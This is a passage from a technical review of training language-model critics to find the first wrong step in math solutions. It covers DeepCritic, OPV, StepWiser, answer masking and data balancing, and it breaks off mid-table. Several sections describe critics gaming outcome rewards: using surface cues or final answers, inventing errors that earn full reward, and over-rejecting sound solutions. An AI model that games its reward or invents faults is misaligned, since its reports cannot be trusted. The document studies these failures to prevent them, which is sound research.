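These thresholds assume that training maximizes the average reward, which is only roughly true of GRPO. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as Tian and colleagues' version does, rewards of 0.8 and 0 on a sound solution produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so lowering the reward for passing it from 1 to 0.8 has no effect. The 0.6 still matters because it ranks a rejection with the wrong location above a pass in the same group.

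### DeepCritic: exact match with human or Monte Carlo labels

*DeepCritic* shows what exact-match training can achieve. Its team began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first fine-tuned it on about 4,500 example critiques.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote these examples about solutions from PRM800K. It critiqued each step separately, then critiqued it again, either checking the step in a different way or looking for faults in its first critique. The team sampled 16 second critiques per step and chose one whose judgment matched the human label. The model then merged both critiques into one text. The second critique was most useful for wrong steps, since in the final set the first critique had misjudged 14% of them but only 3% of the valid steps.

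The team then trained the critic with GRPO and the exact-match reward, using one of two sets of labels. One had 40,700 human-labeled examples from PRM800K. The other had 14,200 solutions by small Qwen models with Monte Carlo labels, under a stricter rule than the usual "at least one success". A step counted as the first wrong step only if two conditions held:

1. From that step and every later one, all of the sampled continuations failed.
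2. From every earlier step, more than half of them reached the right answer.

The team discarded wrong solutions that had no such step. For example, if one continuation recovered after step 2 of the cosine solution, the team would leave that solution out of the training set rather than include it with a false label. The team counted a solution with a right answer as sound only if more than half of the continuations from each step succeeded.

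Fine-tuning on the examples raised the average F1 over six test sets from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning raised it further, to 63.5 with Monte Carlo labels and 67.1 with human labels. The ProcessBench results show where the gains came from. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the critic located the error, and the second is the percentage of sound solutions it accepted.

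| Problem set | Examples only | After RL, Monte Carlo labels | After RL, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.5 / 92.7 | 56.5 / 94.3 | 60.9 / 94.3 |
| MATH | 47.0 / 87.7 | 57.4 / 77.3 | 64.3 / 84.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8 / 76.7 | 49.8 / 68.4 | 52.3 / 72.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2 / 75.1 | 45.8 / 64.3 | 48.0 / 71.0 |

With human labels, the share of errors the critic located rose by 17 to 20 points on every test set, while its acceptance of sound solutions fell by about 4 points on the three harder ones. With Monte Carlo labels, the gains were smaller and acceptance fell by 8 to 11 points. Noisy labels are a plausible cause, since Monte Carlo labeling can mark valid steps as wrong. But the two labeled sets also differ in size, problems and solvers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label quality.

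The drop in acceptance is the opposite of what Tian and colleagues predict for a 0–1 reward, probably because of how the critic behaved before reinforcement learning. It accepted most sound solutions but missed more than half of the errors, so most of the reward it could still gain was on flawed solutions. The threshold calculation applies to a fully trained critic with accurate probability estimates, and this critic may have been far from that point.

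*DeepCritic* has no run that rewards the verdict alone, so it does not show how much the location reward contributed. Fan and colleagues trained the same base model on outcome reward and it got worse at locating errors, which suggests that the location reward helped. But they did not first fine-tune the model on 4,500 critiques, as *DeepCritic* did, and that step alone added 20 points. Their newer base model also reached 85.2 on ProcessBench without any location reward. A clean test would train *DeepCritic*'s fine-tuned model on the same 40,700 examples with only a verdict reward, then compare the two critics.

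### OPV: expert labels where the critic is unsure

Wu and colleagues paid for expert labels but tried to collect them where they would improve the critic most. Their critic, OPV (Outcome-based Process Verifier), started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model already trained to reason at length. To make the experts' work manageable, another model first condensed each long solution into a short series of steps, leaving out dead ends and repeated calculations.

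In each round, the current critic judged every unlabeled solution several times. Its consistency on a solution was the share of judgments in which it named its most common position. If it named step 2 in three of eight judgments and no other position more often, its consistency was 3/8. About 80% of the labeling budget went to solutions with low consistency, meaning below 0.25 in the first round and below 0.5 in the second. The rest went to randomly chosen solutions with high consistency, to catch the critic's confident errors. This way of choosing solutions to label is called active learning.

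The team fine-tuned the critic on critiques, from itself and other models, that named the same position as the expert. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning with the near-miss reward and a variant of GRPO, leaving out trivial cases and those that experts found highly ambiguous. By the end, the team had more than 40,000 expert annotations.

The paper's headline score on its own test set, an F1 of 83.1, counts any rejection of a flawed solution as a success, wherever the critic places the error. When the exact step is required, the F1 is 74.7. This F1 also differs from ProcessBench's, because it combines precision and recall on sound solutions, so accuracy is easier to interpret:

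| What counts as right on a flawed solution | Starting model (%) | OPV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 61.7 | 71.9 |
| The exact step or one next to it | 65.0 | 78.2 |
| Any rejection | 69.4 | 83.1 |

All of these figures come from majority votes over eight critiques. Accuracy on the exact step rose by 10 points, compared with nearly 14 for accuracy on the verdict. The difference consists mostly of near misses, in which the critic chose a step next to the labeled one. These went from 3.3% of all solutions to 6.3%, while larger misses hardly changed. One would expect this from a reward that gives credit for near misses and from labels that can be a step off.

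On ProcessBench, OPV's exact-step accuracy rose from 75.8% to 80.9%, still below the 84.7% of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that Wu and colleagues only prompted. On their own test set, OPV outperformed gpt-oss-120b, which scored 57.9%. They attribute this to subtler errors in the test set's solutions. OPV may also have benefited from learning from the same annotation rules that defined the right answers in that test, including rules on which small flaws to overlook.

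These experiments don't isolate the location reward either. Wu and colleagues tested two earlier versions of the critic, which scored 60.9% and 64.4% on finding the exact step, but these versions also differ in their annotations and training rounds. Tian and colleagues' ablation removes only their perplexity weighting and an averaging rule, and leaves the graded reward in place. The case for rewarding locations therefore rests on the reasoning behind the reward and on before-and-after gains from complete training recipes.

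### Cheaper labels and how to check them

Most projects can't afford tens of thousands of expert labels. One way to cut the cost is to stop labeling each solution at its first error, as *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) does, because a reward for locating that error doesn't require labels for later steps.

A process reward model can also do the labeling. Tian and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to split each solution into steps and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score them, then labeled the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. This gave them 5,760 training examples, half of them solutions with no error. The critic then also learns the labeling model's mistakes. The filter that removes labels contradicting the answer key cannot catch all of these, because a label can correctly mark a solution as wrong but place the first error at the wrong step.

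Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found a way to learn error positions with neither step labels nor an answer key. They insert a plus sign after each step before a candidate error and a minus sign after the candidate itself, then read off how probable a language model finds these signs. The score of position j is

log P(minus after step j) + the sum of log P(plus) over all earlier steps.

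Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 0 of the cosine solution, 0.8 after step 1 and 0.3 after step 2. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, compared with 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for step 1. Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together, so that each can serve as context for the next, and train a process reward model to favor high-scoring positions. On ProcessBench, the trained model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model scoring each solution separately. They had to add a correction because the joint score can become very high when all the solutions get the same label. Their model could label solutions for a critic that writes critiques, though they did not train such a critic.

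A trainer can test labels that locate errors, from any source, by having a model continue the solution from just before the labeled step and from just after it, then comparing how often each reaches the right answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applies this test to steps flagged by a trained judge. Including the flagged step roughly halved the chance of reaching the right answer, while including a random step had no effect. This is good evidence that the flagged steps do damage on average. The evidence is weaker for a single solution, because the test has the same flaws as any Monte Carlo label. It works best as an audit of a whole batch of labels, with random steps as the control.

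### Too many rejections

Rewarding a critic for locating the first wrong step can make it reject sound solutions, as *DeepCritic*'s results on harder problems show. The shift was larger in Tian and colleagues' plain GRPO run on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which used the graded reward. The critic went from accepting 52% of flawed solutions to accepting 8%, and from rejecting 18% of sound solutions to rejecting 43%. This is the direction the threshold calculation predicts, but without a run under a different reward, it is impossible to say how much of the shift the reward caused.

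For versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the calculation suggests making the reward for passing a sound solution equal to the expected reward for rejecting a flawed one, which sets the threshold at 50%. With 0.6 for the rejection and an expected location score of 0.4, the reward for a pass would be 1.0 instead of 0.8. It has to rise as the critic improves, reaching 1.3 at a location score of 0.7. The trainer can estimate the location score from a few hundred labeled solutions and adjust the reward between stages. Nobody seems to have tested this on a math critic. Where GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, changing the reward for a pass will not help, and it is better to adjust the share of sound solutions in the training set.

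A math critic that labels every step could also use a reward developed for AI agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout to find the first mistake in records of agents doing software and computer tasks. Rewarding the model only when every step label matched gave almost no training signal, and softer rewards risked teaching it to flag too many steps. They instead multiplied its accuracy on right steps by its accuracy on wrong steps, then added 0.3 for a correct verdict. A model that flags every step has zero accuracy on the right ones, so the product is zero.

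### When people disagree about the first wrong step

Rewarding the critic only for finding the first wrong step avoids having to decide how to label the later steps that depend on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) deals with the same problem by labeling prefixes, the opening parts of a solution, instead of single steps. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so the label changes from correct to wrong at the first wrong step and stays wrong for every longer prefix.

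But a solver's error may only become visible in a later step. In a case study from *DeepCritic*, the solver has to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. In step 3, it writes that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This is false, because the exponents add up to 2n + 1. For n = 0, the product is 2, while 2² leaves a remainder of 4. In step 4, the solver applies this pattern to several cases with muddled results, and in step 5 it concludes that the remainder is 3, when it is 1. The trained critic judged the pattern in step 3 correct and returned step 4 as the first error. Someone who reads step 3 as a claim would mark it as the first error, while someone who reads it as a loose observation might choose step 4, but an exact-match reward accepts only one of these answers.

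*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an error's origin, where it is made, from its exposure, where it becomes visible. A critic that reads forward checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, and can miss a faulty step that looks plausible. The paper's method, PRO, also checks whether each step properly supports the next one. Where the two checks disagree, PRO splits the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and has a language model choose among them.

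PRO needs no training, and Wang and colleagues tested it only for locating errors, not for labeling a critic's training data. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, its benefit over a forward-only method was modest. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, PRO located 76.8% of the errors, compared with 71.0% for the forward-only method, but it accepted only 90.7% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.4%. With three other models, it located between 0 and 2 points more of the errors. On an artificial addition task of variable length, PRO was slightly worse on the shortest problems but scored 56.5% on the longest, compared with 46.6% for the forward-only method. The gap between an error's origin and its exposure seems to matter little in short school problems but much more in long solutions.

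Clear annotation rules can prevent some disagreements. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence available at that point. With this rule, two annotators agreed on the location of the first mistake with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether a run contained a mistake was only slightly higher, at 0.77. Wu and colleagues told annotators to overlook an imperfect step before the first definite error if two or three sentences could repair it. They kept a flawed solution if at least two of three experts placed the error within a window of two steps.

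These labels are too imprecise for exact match, which would give no reward to a critic that agrees with one expert but not with the recorded label. Near-miss credit solves this but also rewards critiques like B, whose invented error is next to the real one. If the annotations record every expert's choice, the trainer could instead give full reward for any step that an expert marked and none for unmarked neighboring steps. In the remainder problem, that could make both step 3 and step 4 acceptable. In the cosine problem, where the false formula appears explicitly in step 2, a complaint about the subtraction in step 1 would earn no reward.

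## Training on parts of solutions and hiding the final answer

Rewarding the critic for finding the first wrong step reduces the reward for shortcuts, but the critic still sees the final answer and can start from it. A trainer can instead withhold the final answer, so the critic can't judge a solution by whether its answer looks plausible or matches the critic's own. The critic should also be less certain of the outcome before it starts reasoning, which strengthens the information bound described earlier.

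A critic can be trained on partial or masked solutions in three ways. In prefix judging, the critic reads the opening part of a solution and decides whether it contains an error. In chunk judging, it reads the same text but decides only whether the newest chunk is valid, using the earlier chunks as context. In answer masking, it reads the whole solution with the final answer blanked out and decides whether the solution is correct. The table applies all three methods to the cosine solution, in which the solver uses a false formula in step 2 and gets 28 instead of 152.

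| Procedure | What the critic reads | What it judges | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix judging | steps 0 to 3 | whether any of these steps is wrong | incorrect, because of step 2 |
| Chunk judging | steps 0 to 2 as context, then step 3 | whether step 3 is valid | depends on how the labels treat steps after an error |
| Answer masking | steps 0 to 4, without the number 28 | whether the solution is correct | incorrect |

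Masking needs only an answer key, while prefixes and chunks need process labels. Giving a prefix the outcome label of its full solution would be a mistake. Steps 0 and 1 of the cosine solution, for example, are valid but would be labeled "incorrect" because the solver went wrong later. The critic would then learn to predict whether a solver is about to make a mistake, which it can do partly by recognizing hard problems.

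### Signs that the final step dominates

The case for hiding the answer rests partly on a finding mentioned earlier. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that four process reward models (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM) gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower in the two models they trained themselves. Developers often rate a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores, so a low score on the last step can decide the rating.

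Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome because their developers had tuned them to pick the best of several solutions. But the labels may explain part of the pattern. A model trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, and in a wrong solution that chance is lowest once the wrong answer has been stated. Such a model should give the last step a low score even if it takes every step into account.

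Other evidence suggests that reward models do use the steps. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested them on solutions with parts removed. Keeping only the final answer caused the largest errors in the scores, and removing the last half of the steps often did more damage than removing the first steps. These models seem to weight the end of a solution heavily, but they don't seem to judge by the answer alone. Both studies concern models that output scores, and a critic that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

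### How StepWiser trains on chunks

StepWiser is a critic trained to judge a solution one chunk at a time. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 models and used the same models as solvers.

Xiong and colleagues first taught the solvers to divide their own reasoning into chunks. Most earlier methods split a solution at blank lines, which often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces. In one example, a whole step reads "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which contains nothing to check. Xiong and colleagues' rules require each chunk to serve a single purpose, follow one unbroken line of reasoning, and end when the solution enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to checking the result.

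Llama-3.1-70B applied these rules to correct solutions from a pool of 20,000 problems. The team kept only the splits that reproduced the original text exactly, then fine-tuned the solvers on them. The average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller solver and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one, with no loss of accuracy on 500 competition problems.

To label the chunks, the team chose 40,000 problems that the solver sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They had the solver complete each solution 16 times from the end of every chunk and recorded how often it reached the right answer. This gives a success rate before and after each chunk. The team compared three rules for turning these rates into labels:

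- Absolute: the chunk is good if the rate after it is above 0.
- Ratio: the chunk is good if (rate after) / (rate before) is above a threshold γ, set to 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one.
- Effective reward: the chunk is good if (rate after) + α × (change in b) is above 0. Here b is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − rate)⁴, and α is 0.4 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one.

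The absolute rule is the usual hard Monte Carlo label, and the other two account for whether the chunk helped or hurt. The table applies the rules to three invented cases, using the larger model's settings.

| Successes out of 16, before → after | Absolute | Ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 → 2 (step 2 of the cosine solution, say) | good | bad (0.14) | bad (−0.34) |
| 8 → 5 | good | bad (0.63) | good (0.18) |
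| 2 → 8 | good | good (4.0) | good (0.92) |

The absolute rule misses the false formula because two completions recovered from it. A higher absolute threshold would catch it, but would also mark valid steps as bad on hard problems, which the solver rarely gets right. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got worse process reward models when they raised the threshold above one success in eight. Comparing the success rates before and after a chunk largely avoids this error, because both rates come from the same problem.

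The last stage is GRPO. The critic reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and returns "Positive" or "Negative". It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the chunk's label and 0 otherwise. Before training, the team discarded examples with the more common label until both labels were equally common.

Early runs stalled after about 200 steps because the four critiques sampled for a chunk tended to give the same verdict, which left GRPO with no training signal. The team reduced the problem by letting each update raise a token's probability by more than GRPO normally allows, which helps the model keep producing less common outputs.

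### What StepWiser achieved

On ProcessBench, StepWiser scored well above supervised models trained on the same kinds of labels, which output a verdict with no analysis:

| Labels | 1.5B supervised | 1.5B StepWiser | 7B supervised | 7B StepWiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Effective reward | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores for the 7B supervised models, between 38.7 and 40.9, but StepWiser is still at least 12 points ahead. A majority vote over eight judgments added another 1.3 to 2.2 points.

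Xiong and colleagues conclude that labels based on relative progress are better than absolute labels across all their experiments. On ProcessBench, however, only the larger model did better with relative labels, by 7 to 8 points. For the smaller model, the ratio rule tied with the absolute rule, and the effective-reward rule did slightly worse.

The team also removed parts of the method, using the ratio labels:

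| Version | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| No written analysis before the verdict | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| No balancing of the two labels | not reported | 47.9 |
| Splitting at blank lines instead of chunks | 31.0 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on selected critiques instead of reinforcement learning | 23.1 | not reported |

Reinforcement learning made the largest difference in the small model. The alternative, fine-tuning on a fixed set of good critiques selected from samples, did no better than the supervised model without critiques, and its training loss soon stopped falling.

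Written analysis raised the small model's score by only 2 points but the large model's by nearly 13, probably because the larger model writes better analyses. Even without analysis, reinforcement learning raised the score by about 10 points over supervised training. In contrast, Fan and colleagues got almost no improvement when they trained a critic to output labels without reasoning, using only an outcome reward. Rewarding each chunk apparently lets a critic learn even when it writes no analysis.

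Leaving the labels unbalanced made the critic too lenient. On the MATH problems, it accepted 80.2% of sound solutions and located 41.6% of the errors, while the critic trained with balanced labels accepted 72.6% and located 62.6%.

None of these ablations isolates the effect of hiding the rest of the solution, because none includes a critic trained on the same solutions and labels but shown the full text. The closest comparison is with *DeepCritic*, which read whole solutions but also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, in one version, also used Monte Carlo labels. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the critic located the error, and the second is the percentage of sound solutions it accepted. StepWiser's figures are for the effective-reward labels.

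| Problem set | StepWiser, one chunk at a time | *DeepCritic*, whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.5 / 74.5 | 56.5 / 94.3 |
| MATH | 69.2 / 67.4 | 57.4 / 77.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 61.4 / 48.8 | 49.8 / 68.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.4 / 50.6 | 45.8 / 64.3 |
| Average F1 | 61.9 | 61.9 |

The average F1 is the same, but StepWiser finds more errors and rejects many more sound solutions. *DeepCritic* had the advantage of about 4,500 example critiques by a much larger model, so the equal F1 scores do not show that the two formats are equally good. But they give no reason to expect chunk training to produce a higher F1 than whole-solution training.

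The extra rejections arise because a critic that judges every chunk separately can raise a false alarm at each one. If it wrongly rejects 9% of valid chunks and these mistakes are independent, it will accept a sound solution of seven chunks only 52% of the time. Balanced training may add to this, because it teaches the critic that half of all chunks are bad, while a sound solution has none. A trainer could try using somewhat more good chunks than bad, or require stronger evidence before rejecting a chunk, for example by taking several judgments and rejecting only if nearly all are negative.

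Xiong and colleagues also compare StepWiser with RL Tango, which scored 43.9. RL Tango is a critic trained on outcome labels alone, starting from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The comparison supports step-level labels less strongly than they claim, because the two projects differ in much more than their labels, and because Fan and colleagues' outcome-trained critics, which started from newer models, scored higher than StepWiser. The starting model seems to matter at least as much as the labels.

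### What the chunk labels measure

StepWiser prompts the critic to judge whether the new chunk contains "any explicit errors", but the critic's reward depends on how the solver's success rate changed. As with other Monte Carlo labels, the critic can therefore judge a chunk correctly and still lose the reward, for example when a valid chunk starts a long detour on which the solver tends to go wrong.

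Sampling noise adds more wrong labels. Suppose a chunk is harmless and the solver's true success rate is 50% both before and after it. Two sets of 16 completions will still differ by chance, and with γ = 0.7 the ratio rule marks the chunk as bad about 17% of the time. The absolute rule almost never does, because all 16 completions would have to fail. Relative labels therefore catch errors that the solver can recover from, but they also lead to more false complaints about valid steps.

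The difference between validity and the chance of success matters most in solutions that reach the right answer through an invalid step. Zhang and colleagues tested two process reward models on the ProcessBench solutions of this kind. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but one was trained on Monte Carlo labels and the other on human labels. The Monte Carlo version identified the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and the human-label version in 38.2%. The Monte Carlo labels used the absolute rule, so relative labels might do better. But any label based on success rates will tend to miss an error that does not prevent the solver from reaching the right answer.

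For some uses, the chance of success is the right thing to measure. Xiong and colleagues had the 7B solver write one chunk at a time and discard any chunk that StepWiser rejected, with up to five attempts per chunk. With ratio labels, this raised accuracy on the 500 competition problems from 73.3% to 79.0%. Such a search should discard a valid but unpromising chunk, but a critic that reports errors to a reader should not flag it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains some verifiers to predict the chance of success, measured as the share of ten continuations that reach the right answer, and others to predict whether each step is correct, up to and including the first wrong one.

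A chunk reward also does not depend on the critic's explanation, so a false complaint about step 2 of the cosine solution gets the same reward as a sound one. Inventing reasons brings less reward than it does under an outcome reward, because the critic has to be right about each chunk. But each verdict has only two options, so a guess is right half the time on balanced data.

The labels also take a lot of compute. Labeling for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, compared with five days for the reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, chunking cut the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million, but at 16 completions per step, labeling still required about 55 million completions. Models that reason at length would need far more. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting their reasoning at blank lines gives more than 150 steps, and so at least 2,400 completions,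 per solution. They did not try it.

### Whether partial solutions are enough

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, learning to check partial solutions and learning to check whole ones are equally hard. In the full-verification task, the learner reads a whole solution and names the first wrong step, if there is one. In the prefix task, it reads the opening steps of a solution, all valid except possibly the last, and decides whether the last one is valid. The learner sees the true label after each example.

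They count two kinds of mistake separately. A soundness mistake means accepting a wrong step, or naming the first wrong step too late. A completeness mistake means rejecting a valid step, or naming the first wrong step too early. The proof converts a learner for one task into a learner for the other:

1. To judge a full solution with a prefix learner, run it on step 0, then on steps 0 and 1, and so on, and return the first step it rejects. On the cosine solution, a good prefix learner accepts steps 0 and 1 and rejects step 2. Any mistake about the full solution comes from a mistake of the same kind about one prefix.
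2. To judge a prefix with a full-solution learner, fill the prefix up to full length with a step that is always wrong, such as "therefore 0 = 1". If the learner names a step in the original prefix, reject the prefix. If it names one of the added steps, accept it.

The best possible limits on both kinds of mistake are therefore the same for the two tasks, even though a prefix learner gets less feedback. When it wrongly rejects a valid step, it isn't told where the real error was, if there was one.

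The result assumes that the labels are true, that an expert could judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone, and that the set of possible verifiers includes one that always agrees with the expert. The second conversion also needs a step that every verifier in the set rejects. If these conditions hold, hiding later steps has no disadvantage in principle. The theorem doesn't cover noisy Monte Carlo labels or guarantee that GRPO will find a good critic in either format.

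It does affect which prefixes to use. The first conversion runs the learner on every prefix, including the complete solution. If a trainer always cuts off the last step to hide the answer, the critic never practices judging last steps, and some errors appear only there. For example, a proof might deal correctly with even numbers and then claim that the result holds for all integers. Every step before that claim is valid, so a critic trained only on the earlier steps would have no practice in noticing the missing case.

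The result also supports the earlier suggestion to save work by labeling each solution only up to its first error, because in the prefix task the critic never has to judge a step that follows an error.

Training on later chunks can also cause problems, because the critic may accept errors in earlier chunks as facts. In an example from StepWiser, a problem gives the weights of Cindy's schoolbooks and asks for the total. The solution counts two math books and two science books, although the problem never gives those numbers. The critic rightly approves the next chunk, which states the weight of the English book, but its analysis lists the invented count among the facts known from the problem. If the critic missed the invented count when it first appeared, it is unlikely to catch it later.

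The earlier steps are not always enough to judge a step. In the remainder problem from the previous section, a reader who has only seen step 3 can't tell whether the solver means the false pattern as a claim or as a loose observation. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a compromise in which the verifier sees the later steps, to help it understand where the solution is going, but is told to judge each step only by what comes before it. Because the verifier can also see the final answer, this method relies on the model to follow that instruction. A trainer could instead show one or two later steps and leave out the end of the solution, at least for chunks near the beginning.

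### Masking the answer in a full solution

Masking seems to need the fewest resources, since it requires neither step labels nor extra completions. There seems to be no published experiment that compares a math critic trained on masked solutions with the same critic trained on full ones, so the argument for masking relies on reasoning about how it should work and on related experiments with solvers.

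A procedure for removing the answer already exists. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), which tests solvers, used GPT-4o to mask every mention of the answer in a piece of reasoning, including equivalent forms, except in restatements of the question.

The cosine solution shows how difficult it is to hide an answer this way. If the trainer blanks out only the answer in the last line, step 4 reads "therefore n = __", but step 3 still ends in cos 28°. The problem asks for an n with the same cosine as 568°, so the critic can read the answer from step 3.

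Suppose the trainer then blanks out every occurrence of 28. Step 2 becomes cos 208° = cos(−__°), and step 3 becomes cos(−__°) = cos __°. But step 2 also contains the formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the critic can recover the answer with one subtraction, 180 − 208 = −28.

The trainer could blank out the formula as well. That would hide the answer, but it would also hide the error, which is the formula itself. No mask can hide this solution's answer and leave its error visible. This conflict will be common, because the steps of a complete solution are supposed to determine its answer.

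Evidence from solvers supports this. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tried to experiment with pieces of a model's own successful reasoning without giving away the rest of the solution. Even with the final expression removed, the full reasoning failed a check for predictability on all 150 problems. Screening for particular words did not remove the information either.

Masking also leaves the critic free to solve the problem itself. Some prompts require this, including one used by Zhou and colleagues that tells the verifier to produce its own solution and final answer before giving a verdict. A critic that gets 152 can compare it with the 28 it recovered from step 2 and reject the solution without identifying what is wrong with the formula. It has to read a little more of the solution than before, but it still doesn't have to check the steps. If the mask hid the answer completely,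 the critic would have no final answer to compare with its own, but it could still compare intermediate results or guess from the difficulty of the problem.

Hiding the answer also rules out some legitimate checks. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a verifier that works backwards from the final result to see whether the problem and established facts justify it. Substituting the answer back into the problem, as described earlier, is another. A critic trained only on masked solutions would get no practice at either check.

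More seriously, masking can make the outcome label reward false critiques. Suppose a solver correctly shows that cos 568° = cos 152° but then writes n = 28 in the last line. If the 28 is masked, every visible step is valid, but the outcome label is still "incorrect". A critic that correctly finds no error in the visible steps then gets no reward, while one that invents an error gets full reward. The trainer could remove wrong solutions whose only error is under the mask, but finding them requires the step labels that masking was meant to avoid.

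A trainer who wants to try masking should first measure how often a model can recover the hidden answer from the rest of the solution. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) provides a suitable method, although it was designed to show when a model settles on an answer. It cuts the reasoning off at successive points, has the model state an answer within 64 tokens, and checks whether it matches the answer the full reasoning reached, right or wrong. The trainer could do the same with masked solutions, preferably ones with wrong answers. A model that returns 28 for the cosine problem has almost certainly taken it from the solution. If the solution had reached the correct answer, 152, a model that returned it could have solved the problem itself.

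A controlled experiment would train three copies of one critic on the same solutions with the same outcome labels. One copy would read the full solutions, one would read them without their final answers, and one would read them with an equal number of other values blanked out. The third copy is needed because any missing number makes a solution harder to follow, which might change how the critic reads it. All three would then judge complete ProcessBench solutions, with separate scores for solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step and for solutions whose first error is in the last step. If hiding the answer teaches step checking, the copy trained without answers should locate more errors than the other two copies in the solutions with right answers. The scores on last-step errors would show how much the critic has lost by never seeing how a solution ends.

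## Balancing the training data so that surface cues do not predict the label

Even when the final answer is hidden, a critic can judge a solution by its length or style. If such a cue predicts the label in the training set, outcome reward reinforces relying on it. Suppose that 80% of the long solutions are flawed and 80% of the short ones are sound. A critic that rejects long solutions and accepts short ones gets 80% of the available reward without checking any steps. If half of the solutions of each length are flawed, the same strategy gets only 50%, the same as random guessing.

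A trainer can balance the data by pairing every flawed solution with a sound one that has the same surface cue. The alternative is to keep the whole training set and reweight it. If 80 of 100 long solutions are flawed and 20 are sound, weighting each flawed solution by 0.625 and each sound one by 2.5 gives both classes a total weight of 50. Reweighting discards no data, but each of the 20 sound solutions then counts four times as much as a flawed one, which also magnifies the effect of any wrong labels among them.

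Outcome labels cannot balance the final answer as a cue, because they depend only on whether that answer matches the key. Balancing it requires process labels and solutions that reach the right answer through an invalid step. In the cosine problem, a solver might claim that an angle's cosine depends only on its distance from the nearest multiple of 180°. Both 208° and 152° are 28° from 180°, so the claim leads to the right answer, 152. But it is false, because 28° is also 28° from 0°, its nearest multiple of 180°, and has a different cosine. If the training set pairs this solution with a sound one, the critic cannot use the final answer to tell which is flawed.

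### Equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions

The simplest cue is the overall share of flawed solutions. The critic in *Critique to Verify* began to reject everything when about three quarters of its training solutions were wrong, and training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains its critic and a solver in turns, had the same problem because the solver's answers were mostly wrong at first. When critiques of a solution disagree, GRPO reinforces the right verdict, which is usually "incorrect" if most of the training solutions are wrong.

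*RL Tango* keeps all the solutions but scales each one's advantage in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, right or wrong. This reduces the imbalance between the classes but doesn't remove it. With 75 wrong solutions and 25 right ones, each right solution counts √3 (about 1.73) times as much as a wrong one, and the wrong solutions together have about 1.73 times the influence of the right ones, down from three times.

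*CoVerRL* (2026) argues that balanced sampling is equivalent to training on preferences between sound and flawed solutions. A short calculation shows the connection. Let a be the chance that the critic accepts a sound solution and b the chance that it accepts a flawed one. With equal numbers of both, the average outcome reward is

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

A critic that always gives the same verdict accepts sound and flawed solutions at the same rate (a = b) and earns an average reward of ½. To earn more, it has to accept sound solutions more often than flawed ones. It can do this with any cue that separates the two classes, so balancing their numbers is not enough to make it check steps.

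### Critics that favor predictable text

A subtler cue is how closely a solution resembles the critic's own writing. Tian and colleagues studied this cue with the matched solutions described earlier, in which Qwen2-7B-Instruct, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gave the same final answer to the same problem from the MATH test set. They discarded solutions whose process reward model scores conflicted with the answer key. The final test set has 630 groups of three, half with right answers and half with wrong ones.

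Tian and colleagues measure leniency with the balance indicator, which is the false positive rate (flawed solutions accepted) minus the false negative rate (sound solutions rejected). The table gives its values before any training, in percentage points.

| Critic | LLaMA's solutions | Mistral's solutions | Qwen2's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
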